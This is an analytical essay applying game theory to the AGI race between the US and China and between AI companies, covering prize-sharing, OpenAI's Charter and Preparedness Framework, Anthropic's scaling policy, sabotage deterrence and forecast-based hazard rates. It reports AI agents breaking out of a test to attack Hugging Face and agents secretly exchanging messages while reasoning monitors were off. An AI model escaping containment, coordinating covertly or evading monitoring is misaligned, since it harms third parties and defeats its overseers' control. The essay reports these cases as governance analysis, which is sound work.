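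In another case, one country has a lead slightly larger than the advantage its rival could gain by racing. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. The paper calls this "Subversion". The leader has too much to lose from an accident, while the follower will probably lose unless it races. If both countries pause in this model, one still goes on to win safely, so the results apply better to an agreement to go slowly than to a permanent ban.

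Shared danger also does not always slow competitors down. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the AGI race as a preemption game with existential risk to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for racing. He argued that superintelligence would be decisive and that an authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent. He also thought racing could make the outcome safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for extra safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

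The argument is strongest if losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10% risk, even though that risk threatens everyone else too. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control for this reason. They liken this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

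Katzke and Futerman mainly object that a decisive prize makes a comfortable lead hard to keep. If China can steal American research, it will keep pace. If it can't, it has a reason to attack the American data centers before the project is finished. China would have no such reason if it thought it could still win, but then the race must be close, and the United States has no lead to use for safety.

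They see two more dangers if the prize is decisive. An AI that could overwhelm every army could also overwhelm the country that built it, and the very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government and end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

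Katzke and Futerman see the race as a stag hunt, which they illustrate with payoffs of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table gives these payoffs only if the second country's score comes first.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will.

This doesn't contradict their example with the 10% and 20% risks. A country can prefer joint restraint and still race because it distrusts its rival. In the example, the United States would hold back if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20% to less than 10%. The argument shows that racing is self-defeating when joint restraint is achievable, not that a country should hold back alone.

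*Against racing to AGI* goes further. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. It lowers the payoff when both race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and then the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning might not be decisive. The paper points out that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

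However, racing alone and joint restraint are now both worth 3. A country never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if the other country races. Any doubt about whether the rival will hold back therefore justifies racing. The paper cautions against reading much into the exact numbers, and a small change would break the tie. If racing alone also carried some of the catastrophic risk, its value would fall below 3 and the game would become a stag hunt.

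The paper's stronger argument is that a country's choice influences its rival's. China is less likely to race if the United States holds back, partly because an American race would convince Chinese leaders that they have no alternative. If China were certain to answer an American race with its own, the United States would get 1 by racing, with the final payoffs. It would do better by holding back if there were then at least a one-in-three chance that China would hold back too.

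*Against racing to AGI* found little evidence in 2025 that China was racing. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, based on China's public statements and actions. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China, which a country fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. If neither country is yet racing at full speed, each still has some influence over whether the other starts. But public behavior can't rule out a secret program, and a more decisive prize gives a country more reason to hide one.

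Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on how the leader uses its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would use that lead to work on safety, since the government has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its makers intend.

Much of the disagreement about racing is about how bad losing would be compared with a disaster. At a 15% risk of disaster, a government that considers losing as bad as a disaster will rush in the last round of the earlier example, even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. A government that thinks a disaster is as bad as winning is good will hold back if it trusts its rival enough, but it will rush too if it knows its rival holds the first view. When the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he thought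 it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of humanity, the opposite of "Better dead than Red".

The argument that a country can influence a rival by holding back is also weakest at the end of a race. Early on, the rival can see that the country is holding back and decide to do the same. In the last round, the rival has to choose before it knows whether the country held back, so holding back can no longer affect that choice.

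## Agreements and threats that change the last move

Holding back in the last round can't influence a rival, but the two sides can agree beforehand to change what each gains or loses in that round, for instance by promising the loser part of the prize. They can also threaten to wreck any project that gets too close to winning.

### Sharing the prize

The gain from a last-minute rush depends on the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner of a prize V has promised the loser a share s. The winner keeps (1 − s)V and the loser gets sV, so the gap is (1 − 2s)V. Each percentage point of V promised to the loser narrows the gap by two points, because it lowers the winner's payoff and raises the loser's by the same amount.

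In the earlier race with a random end, a prize of 1,000 and a one-round edge, restraint could hold only if the hazard was at most 9%. If the loser gets 45% of the prize, the gap between the winner's and loser's shares falls to 100 and the limit rises to 23%. With an equal split, the limit rises to 50%, the same as with no prize.

Sharing the prize is not enough by itself to deter a rush in a known last round. With ordinary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a developer still gains 2 points by rushing alone when the prize is split equally. But with sharing, a smaller risk of disaster is enough to deter a rush. The table below assumes, as before, that a lone rusher wins 70% of the time instead of 50% unless there is a disaster, and that the ordinary payoffs are too small to matter. The last two columns also assume that a disaster is as bad as winning the whole prize is good.

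| Loser's share | Risk above which rushing alone stops paying, if a disaster is worth 0 | The same limit, if a disaster is as bad as winning is good | Confidence in the rival needed at a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 12% | 76% |
| 10% | 24% | 10% | 60% |
| 25% | 17% | 6% | 38% |
| 40% | 7% | 3% | 15% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A guaranteed quarter of the prize halves the confidence that a developer needs in its rival.

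In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies sign a commitment, in advance, to donate part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. The rate depends on the size of the profits relative to world economic output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Donation from profits in this band |
|---|---|
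| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company that earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion donates about $488 billion, or 10% of its profits.

The promise costs little while success is unlikely and far off. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate a present cost of about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060. If a company had an even chance of earning them every year from next year on, the cost at the same discount rate would be about $2.4 trillion. Their legal argument also favors signing early, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what the company could expect when it made the commitment. A company that is already close to success has much less reason to sign.

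The Windfall Clause would slow a race less than a payment to the loser would. The money goes to humanity broadly, so a 10% donation narrows the gap between winning and losing by only 10%. In the example with a prize of 1,000, the donation raises the tolerable hazard from 9.0% to 9.5%. O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality, and wanted signatories always to have a reason to earn more. They also suggest that spreading the money across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists a related aim of sharing AI profits, which is to avoid widening the gap between leading and lagging nations.

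Governments have traded benefits for restraint before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. But a government that fears domination wants security more than money or technology, and a share of the profits doesn't provide security.

### Why the winner may not pay

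O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could escape their promise through loopholes or creative accounting, and they concede that the clause probably can't stop a company from deliberately breaking it. The problem is worse if the winner is too strong for anyone to sue.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why two states may fight even though both would prefer a deal. Suppose one of them is growing stronger. To keep the peace, it has to promise the other at least as much as the other could get by fighting now. Once it is stronger, it will want to break that promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it fights while it still has a good chance of winning.

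Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 point a year. They value next year's benefit at 95% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 20 points. A war destroys a fifth of the benefit and gives the rest to the winner. Today the states are evenly matched, so each can expect 8 points from fighting. Next year the rising state would win 90% of the time and could expect 14.4 points from a war, so it can't credibly promise to accept less. The most it can offer today is all of this year's benefit plus the 5.6 points that remain from next year on, which are worth about 5.3 today. That total of 6.3 points is less than the 8 the declining state can expect from fighting now, so the declining state attacks. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to rise only to 70%, it could credibly offer about 9.4 points, and the two could stay at peace.

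Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts between periods by more than the two sides save by not fighting. A decisive prize is the extreme case. If next year's winner could take everything without a fight, its credible offer in the example would fall to the 1 point available today. A promise of a quarter of the prize is then worth nothing to a developer that doesn't expect the winner to keep it.

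Powell argues that even if supremacy can't be divided, there is always some agreement that both sides would prefer to a costly fight. For example, they could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as in a war but none of the destruction. The real obstacle is that whoever lost the draw could still start the war.

One option is for the rising side to pay the other before the race ends, while both can still enforce the bargain. In Powell's model, the rising side can pay only what it has today, which may be a small part of what it will have later. The side that is paid early may also keep the payment and leave the agreement. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

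Rivals could instead exchange concessions in small steps. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also provides military strength. The states never fight if each small piece of land shifts the balance only slightly, but they may fight over a mountain pass that shifts it a lot. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the pass would have to raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points for war to break out. Two AI developers could similarly share technology or slow down in stages, as long as no single stage gave either a decisive advantage, though AI that rapidly improves itself might create a stage that does.

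Joint ownership would give both rivals a share of the prize no matter who finishes first, but the owners can change the terms. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits. Its 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave its nonprofit parent a stake that the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) values at close to $200 billion. The exchange may have been fair, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, but the company and its investors changed a promise about extreme success before profits were high enough for it to apply.

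Outside enforcement works if somebody is stronger than the winner. A government can make a company pay as long as the company depends on its courts, police and power grid. Two superpowers have no such authority above them. Even a reliable bargain between countries may not satisfy the people who make the decisions. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction chooses war because victory helps it stay in power, although the country as a whole would do better with a settlement.

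### A promise to step aside

A company can also promise to leave the race if it is losing. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

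If rounds are monthly, two years before the expected finish is 24 rounds from the end. Backward induction predicts that both sides will be rushing by then, while OpenAI's Charter requires one of them to stop. This promise also avoids part of Powell's problem, because the side that is behind stops before anyone is strong enough to take everything. OpenAI would still have to trust the winner afterward.

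Stepping aside can be in a company's own interest. Suppose a company that has fallen behind has a 30% chance of winning, but continuing the race carries a 10% risk of disaster. If it stops, its rival succeeds safely. If the company values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, it should step aside when it values the rival's success at 0.73 or more. If the risk of disaster is 30%, a value of 0.41 is enough. A share of the winner's profits would make the rival's success worth more to the company.

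The promise has weaknesses even if OpenAI means to keep it. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify, and two companies with the same policy could each believe it was ahead. A rival might also rush to qualify first, since OpenAI would then stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise discourages this only by requiring that the rival be safety-conscious.

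Executives disputed the clause early on. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made preserving the clause his top safety demand, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the deal would let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI, and concluded that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman told the reporters he did not remember his confrontation with Amodei over this.

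The clause survived the 2025 restructuring, at least on paper. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a headquarters outside California, but revising the Charter is not one of them. Delaware also set a condition that the company use the Charter's principles, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

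Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published in April, left out the Charter's promise to step aside. He foresees periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. But OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, and the clause was still on its website in late June.

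OpenAI has not stepped aside for anyone. Farrow and Marantz suggest the moment to do so had arguably come by June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that the commitment still stands, and to describe its preparations to carry it out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

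The memorandum could make it easier for OpenAI to step aside. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not its stockholders' financial interests. If leaving a race counts as a safety question, the directors could not treat investors' losses as a reason to continue. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

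### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state is in danger whenever a rival gets close to superintelligence, because the rival may lose control of the system or keep control and use it. They therefore expect states to disable such a project before it succeeds. If all states expect this threat to be carried out, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

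*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. It also suggests that such a standoff may be the default, in which case it could arise without any treaty.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) addresses the finality of the prize by having the likely loser sabotage its rival just before the finish. This threat is more believable than a threat to start a nuclear war over skipped safety tests, because a state that sabotages a dangerous rival improves its own position. If the rival stops a lone sprint in the last round with probability m, the sprinter's chance of winning falls from 70% to 0.7(1 − m). Once m exceeds about 29%, sprinting gives a state a lower chance of winning than the 50% it would have by holding back.

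States have used sabotage before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But these cases are weak evidence that the threat of sabotage deters states, since all three countries pursued the technology anyway and North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

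The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* favors deterrence because it would slow both sides down, but warns that the milder forms of sabotage may stop working. If developers learn to protect their projects from spies and hackers, the only threat left will be a missile strike, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

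States may also disagree about what justifies an attack. A training run for a commercial model may look much like the start of a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. The source of an attack may be just as unclear. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, its government could easily have taken the accident for sabotage.

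The most serious problem may be that sabotage also works against a rival that has kept its promises. Suppose two evenly matched developers are both holding back in the last round, and one has a 50% chance of disabling the other if it attacks. Attacking raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, a larger gain than it could get by cutting safety, and the victim has no time to respond. Sabotage then gives developers another way to break their restraint in the last round, and if both expect an attack then, each has a reason to strike in the round before.

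Powell's analysis of first strikes shows when this danger is greatest. Two patient states can't find a division of the benefits that both prefer to attacking if the advantage of striking first is large compared with what fighting would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, peace fails once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. If war destroys only 2%, a difference of about 2 points is enough. Covert sabotage that destroys little of the benefits therefore makes the threat more believable but also makes striking first more tempting.

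A state that is falling behind faces more pressure to attack as the end of the race nears, because it can stop the leader only before the finish, and each month of delay gives the leader time to strengthen its defenses. The state may prefer to attack early on doubtful evidence rather than wait too long. Powell adds that a state may attack because guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it.

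Both sides would have less reason to strike first if each could still retaliate after losing its own data centers. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines for this purpose. A state might similarly keep its means of sabotage separate from its AI projects, but it would have to convince its rival that its ability to sabotage would survive an attack.

### Catching a sprint in time

Promises and threats both depend on detecting a sprint before it succeeds. Faster detection shortens each round, but near the finish, the chance of catching the sprinter at all matters more. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project, and the other side can always stop a project it knows about.

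| Time the secret project needs | Chance of discovery before it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Six months | 74% |
| Two months | 36% |
| One month | 20% |

In the earlier example, a 29% chance of failure was enough to deter a sprint, so these inspections would deter the two longer projects but not the one that takes a month. If AI speeds up research, inspections that once worked can become too slow, even though the inspectors are as good as before.

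Proposals for monitoring large training runs generally start with the hardware, because such runs need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Governments could register the chips and let inspectors visit the data centers. The chips could also keep a secure record of what they compute, which inspectors could check by repeating small samples of the work. This would let inspectors confirm that a run stayed below an agreed size without learning all of the developer's secrets.

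This would be less useful if the decisive step took little computing power. A developer might find a much more efficient method, or secretly do research with models it has already trained while its data centers appeared to be doing ordinary work. Inspectors would then need access to the research itself, like the outside evaluators whom Fudenberg and Koh want to place inside companies.

Those evaluators could still miss things the company doesn't understand. Not For Private Gain reports that as early as May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, one of its teams noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages but didn't understand what this meant. The software that monitors the models' reasoning was not running on those tests.

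More sensitive monitoring may also produce more false alarms. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one over two years is 21%. An agreement could survive a false alarm that led to an inspection, but under MAIM the alarm might lead to an attack.

Even accurate information can bring a conflict closer. Powell points out that Britain was unsure in the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions hoping to satisfy him. It went to war after it grew more confident that it could not accept what he wanted. If inspectors reported that a rival was a month from a decisive advantage and would not stop, a government that had been waiting for better evidence might attack at once.

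## Whether transformative AI makes the end feel near enough to defect

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. By late 2026, some forecasters thought it could be about a year away. If AI companies and governments agree with these forecasters, they may conclude that too few rounds remain to make restraint worthwhile. Evidence of this would come from the hazard rates that the forecasts imply and from what companies and governments have done as the forecasts got shorter.

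### From forecasts to hazard rates

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its AI timelines sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

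The AI Futures Project's main new evidence came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of AI contributing that much by November.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of chips, but still sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%.

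If the risk is the same in every month, these forecasts imply the following hazards:

| Forecast | Hazard per month | Hazard per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project, high end) | 7% | 21% |
| 35% before 2028 (AI Futures Project, low end) | 3% | 9% |
| 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo's minimum) | 3% | 8% |
| 20% before 2029 (Erdil) | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 50% by mid-2040 (Erdil) | 0.4% | 1.3% |

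The limits for restraint come from the earlier race with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which rushing alone in the deciding round raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Here those payoffs are monthly, so a prize of 100 is worth almost three years of joint restraint, a prize of 1,000 about 28 years, and a prize of 10,000 about 280 years. The table below puts the limits in the same form as the AI Futures Project's forecast, showing the highest chance of the race ending before 2028 at which restraint can last, depending on how long rivals take to notice and respond to a breach.

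| Prize | One week | One month | One quarter | Half a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99% | 97% | 83% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 73% | 51% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 35% | 22% | 16% |

With a prize of 100, restraint can survive across the whole range from 35% to 65%. With a prize of 1,000, it can survive across the whole range if rivals respond within a month, but only in the lower half if they need three months. With a prize of 10,000 and a one-month response time, it fails almost everywhere in the range. So two companies could accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether the end is near enough to defect, if they assume different prizes or response times.

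These figures assume that the advantage from a breach lasts only one round. If it lasts to the finish and rivals respond within a month, the limits fall to 70%, 13% and 1.4%. Erdil's two forecasts imply chances of about 11% and 6% before 2028. With a prize of 1,000, restraint could therefore last among companies that agree with Erdil, but not among those that agree with the AI Futures Project.

A shared danger, by contrast, makes restraint easier to sustain. If all sides rushing in the deciding round would have a 10% chance of destroying the prize, and the advantage again lasts one round, restraint can hold even when each round has a 20% chance of being the last, however large the prize. With monthly rounds, this means restraint can hold even with a 95% chance that the race ends before 2028.

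Nobody knows the response time. Outside evaluators with access to a company's staff and systems might notice a breach within weeks, but a rival may then need months to train a model in reply. Between the United States and China, which have no inspectors in each other's laboratories, three or six months seems more realistic than one. The prize is even harder to measure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors it sees a total market of $30 trillion. Even split among several firms, a market of that size would far exceed ordinary profits, and a government that fears domination may not measure the prize in money.

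### What the conversion leaves out

The hazard probably isn't constant. Suppose a company thinks the race has a 50% chance of ending before 2028. If that risk is spread evenly from November 2026, the hazard is 4.9% a month. If it all falls in the second half of 2027, the hazard is 11% a month from July, above the 9% limit for a prize of 1,000. If the company expected the hazard to stay that high, restraint would unravel from July back to the present.

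But the hazard can also fall. Suppose a company gives equal weight to those even odds and to Erdil's median of 2040. Its hazard starts at 2.7% a month. Each month that passes without an end makes Erdil's view more plausible, so the hazard drops to 2.1% after a year and 1.5% after two. Such a company might be most tempted to rush now, and less tempted later if nothing happens. It also has no future date when it is certain to defect, so it can't reason backward from one.

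The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. A company deciding whether to hold back needs to know how long the race would last if every company did. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project modeled a rule under which companies must wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much better model to develop its successors. If the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of about 3.5 to 5 months. Moving the even-odds date above back by four months lowers the hazard from 4.9% to 3.8% a month. Restraint thus makes further restraint a little easier to sustain, but moving a company from the bottom row of the table to safety would take a much longer delay.

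How near the end feels also depends on which milestone decides the race. AI that beats every expert might not give its owner a decisive advantage, for the reasons Narayanan, Kapoor and Fearon give. Or the race could be decided earlier, once a company has automated its own research. One of the AI Futures Project's models puts the median date for that milestone in February 2027, which implies a hazard of about 20% a month. The forecasters' overall estimate is later, and they call their analysis of why their old model failed highly preliminary.

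Most importantly, the people who make forecasts are not the people who decide whether to rush. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years, which is consistent with almost any hazard. By October 2026, company leaders and researchers at a conference in Berkeley seemed much more worried. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an undercurrent of "fear and dread bordering on panic". But we can't infer a date from that mood, or infer what Chinese leaders believe from one conference in California.

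Beliefs can also change faster than agreements can. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, but a large revision came in November. Two companies that agreed to hold back in August, when the end seemed more than two years away, might have found by Christmas that the terms no longer deterred either from defecting.

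### What unraveling would look like

If restraint is unraveling, we would expect companies to relax their safety rules as the end of the race seems closer, even if no rival has relaxed its own. We would also expect their leaders to give the nearness of the end as a reason. They might argue that there will soon be no time to respond if a rival speeds up, or that a promise about next year is worthless because the race will be over by then.

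A company that relaxes its rules only after a rival does is closer to playing a trigger strategy, which can support restraint, than to defecting because the end is near. The two can look alike from the outside because both end with weaker rules, so the order of events matters in telling them apart.

Other motives lead to different predictions:

| | Unraveling | Commercial pressure | Fear of disaster |
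|---|---|---|---|
| The expected end moves closer | Restraint weakens | Little change | Restraint grows |
| The expected end moves further away | Restraint recovers | Little change | Restraint may weaken |
| Which rules a company relaxes first | Rules on training and research | Rules on releasing products | None |

The last row follows from what a company stands to gain under each motive. A company earns revenue from the products it sells, so commercial pressure mainly pushes it to drop rules that delay a release. But a company may win a decisive prize with a model it never sells, so if it fears losing that prize, it will most want to drop limits on training and on using its best models for research.

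### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, sets out the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

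The clause is poor evidence of unraveling because it depends on a rival's actions and mentions no date. It allows limited retaliation, which is slow because OpenAI has to investigate first. It could still start a chain of small reductions in safeguards. If each company keeps its safeguards just above those of the least careful one, a single careless company can weaken the safeguards of all the others, whether or not the end is near.

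Elsewhere in the same framework, OpenAI's rules become stricter near the end of the race. The company must halt development if a model can fully automate AI research and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards. One sign of such automation would be several months in which improvements on the scale of a new generation take a fifth as long as they did in 2024. A company that expected to rush at the finish would have little reason to write such a rule.

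But the clause about rivals covers this level too, so if another company passed the level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements at the most dangerous point of the race. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is about to finish. OpenAI also expected to revise the framework before it had such a model, so the rule may no longer be in place when it is needed.

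Anthropic's change of policy is a better candidate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that commitment with plans the company expects to carry out alone and industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

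Anthropic cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew its promise because it expected others to rush, which is how unraveling spreads from a later round to an earlier one.

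But Anthropic did not say that the race was about to end. Its argument would be the same if the race had a hundred years to run, because holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage in any round. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, came closest to giving a reason based on time. According to PC Gamer, he told *Time* magazine that "with the rapid advance of AI" it did not seem sensible to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rapid progress can mean that the end is near, but it can also mean that a pause loses a company more customers per month.

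Giving up an unconditional promise doesn't necessarily weaken cooperation. A rival has no reason to return restraint that it will get anyway. Anthropic's new policy includes two commitments to delay development and deployment that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant.
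- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The second commitment is a kind of tit-for-tat with a demanding condition, since a single secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing good enough evidence, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

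Neither commitment applies to a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive, which is also where the race models predict the most rushing. The policy does not require Anthropic to rush or to delay in that case. The July 2026 version still had an appendix on competitors.

The case could arise soon. Anthropic's working definition of a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic was already close to that by November. Amodei, its chief executive, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is doubtful that any of them has a significant lead.

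Governments were talking about winning before the recent forecasts appeared. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. If the belief that the race will soon end were driving American policy, cooperation with China should have become less likely over the following year. But in September 2026, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence supported placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. These are small steps, and a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. Rendall and colleagues found little sign in the public record that China is in an all-out race.

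### Slowing down as the end gets closer

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the speed of AI progress as a reason to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

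He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are worth studying, so extra time has become more valuable. This reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion from backward induction, because a round near the end is worth more to a company that can use it to prevent a disaster, and such a company may hold back more as fewer rounds remain.

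Anthropic then acted on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and said developers had to slow down enough to get through it safely. Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on the capabilities of future ones.

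Both measures restrict training and research, the activities a company about to sprint should be least willing to restrict. Anthropic's policy on competitors did not clearly require either. Nine months earlier, as Semafor reported, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulation.

The amount of restraint depends on how one measures it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though this may be slightly too low. The postponement is shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. If the company kept up the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar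 work by about four.

Both men can be right. If the next product arrives six weeks late, Anthropic may lose customers and revenue. But in a race for a decisive prize, the finishing date is what counts, and Anthropic has pushed its own back by a few days. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so those few days use up about 1% of it. A company that planned to rush in the last round could easily accept such a short delay.

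The delay may even help Anthropic compete. One of its two main purposes is to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too. Preventing theft helps a leader stay ahead, so a company would have reason to improve security whether it wanted a safer race or only wanted to win.

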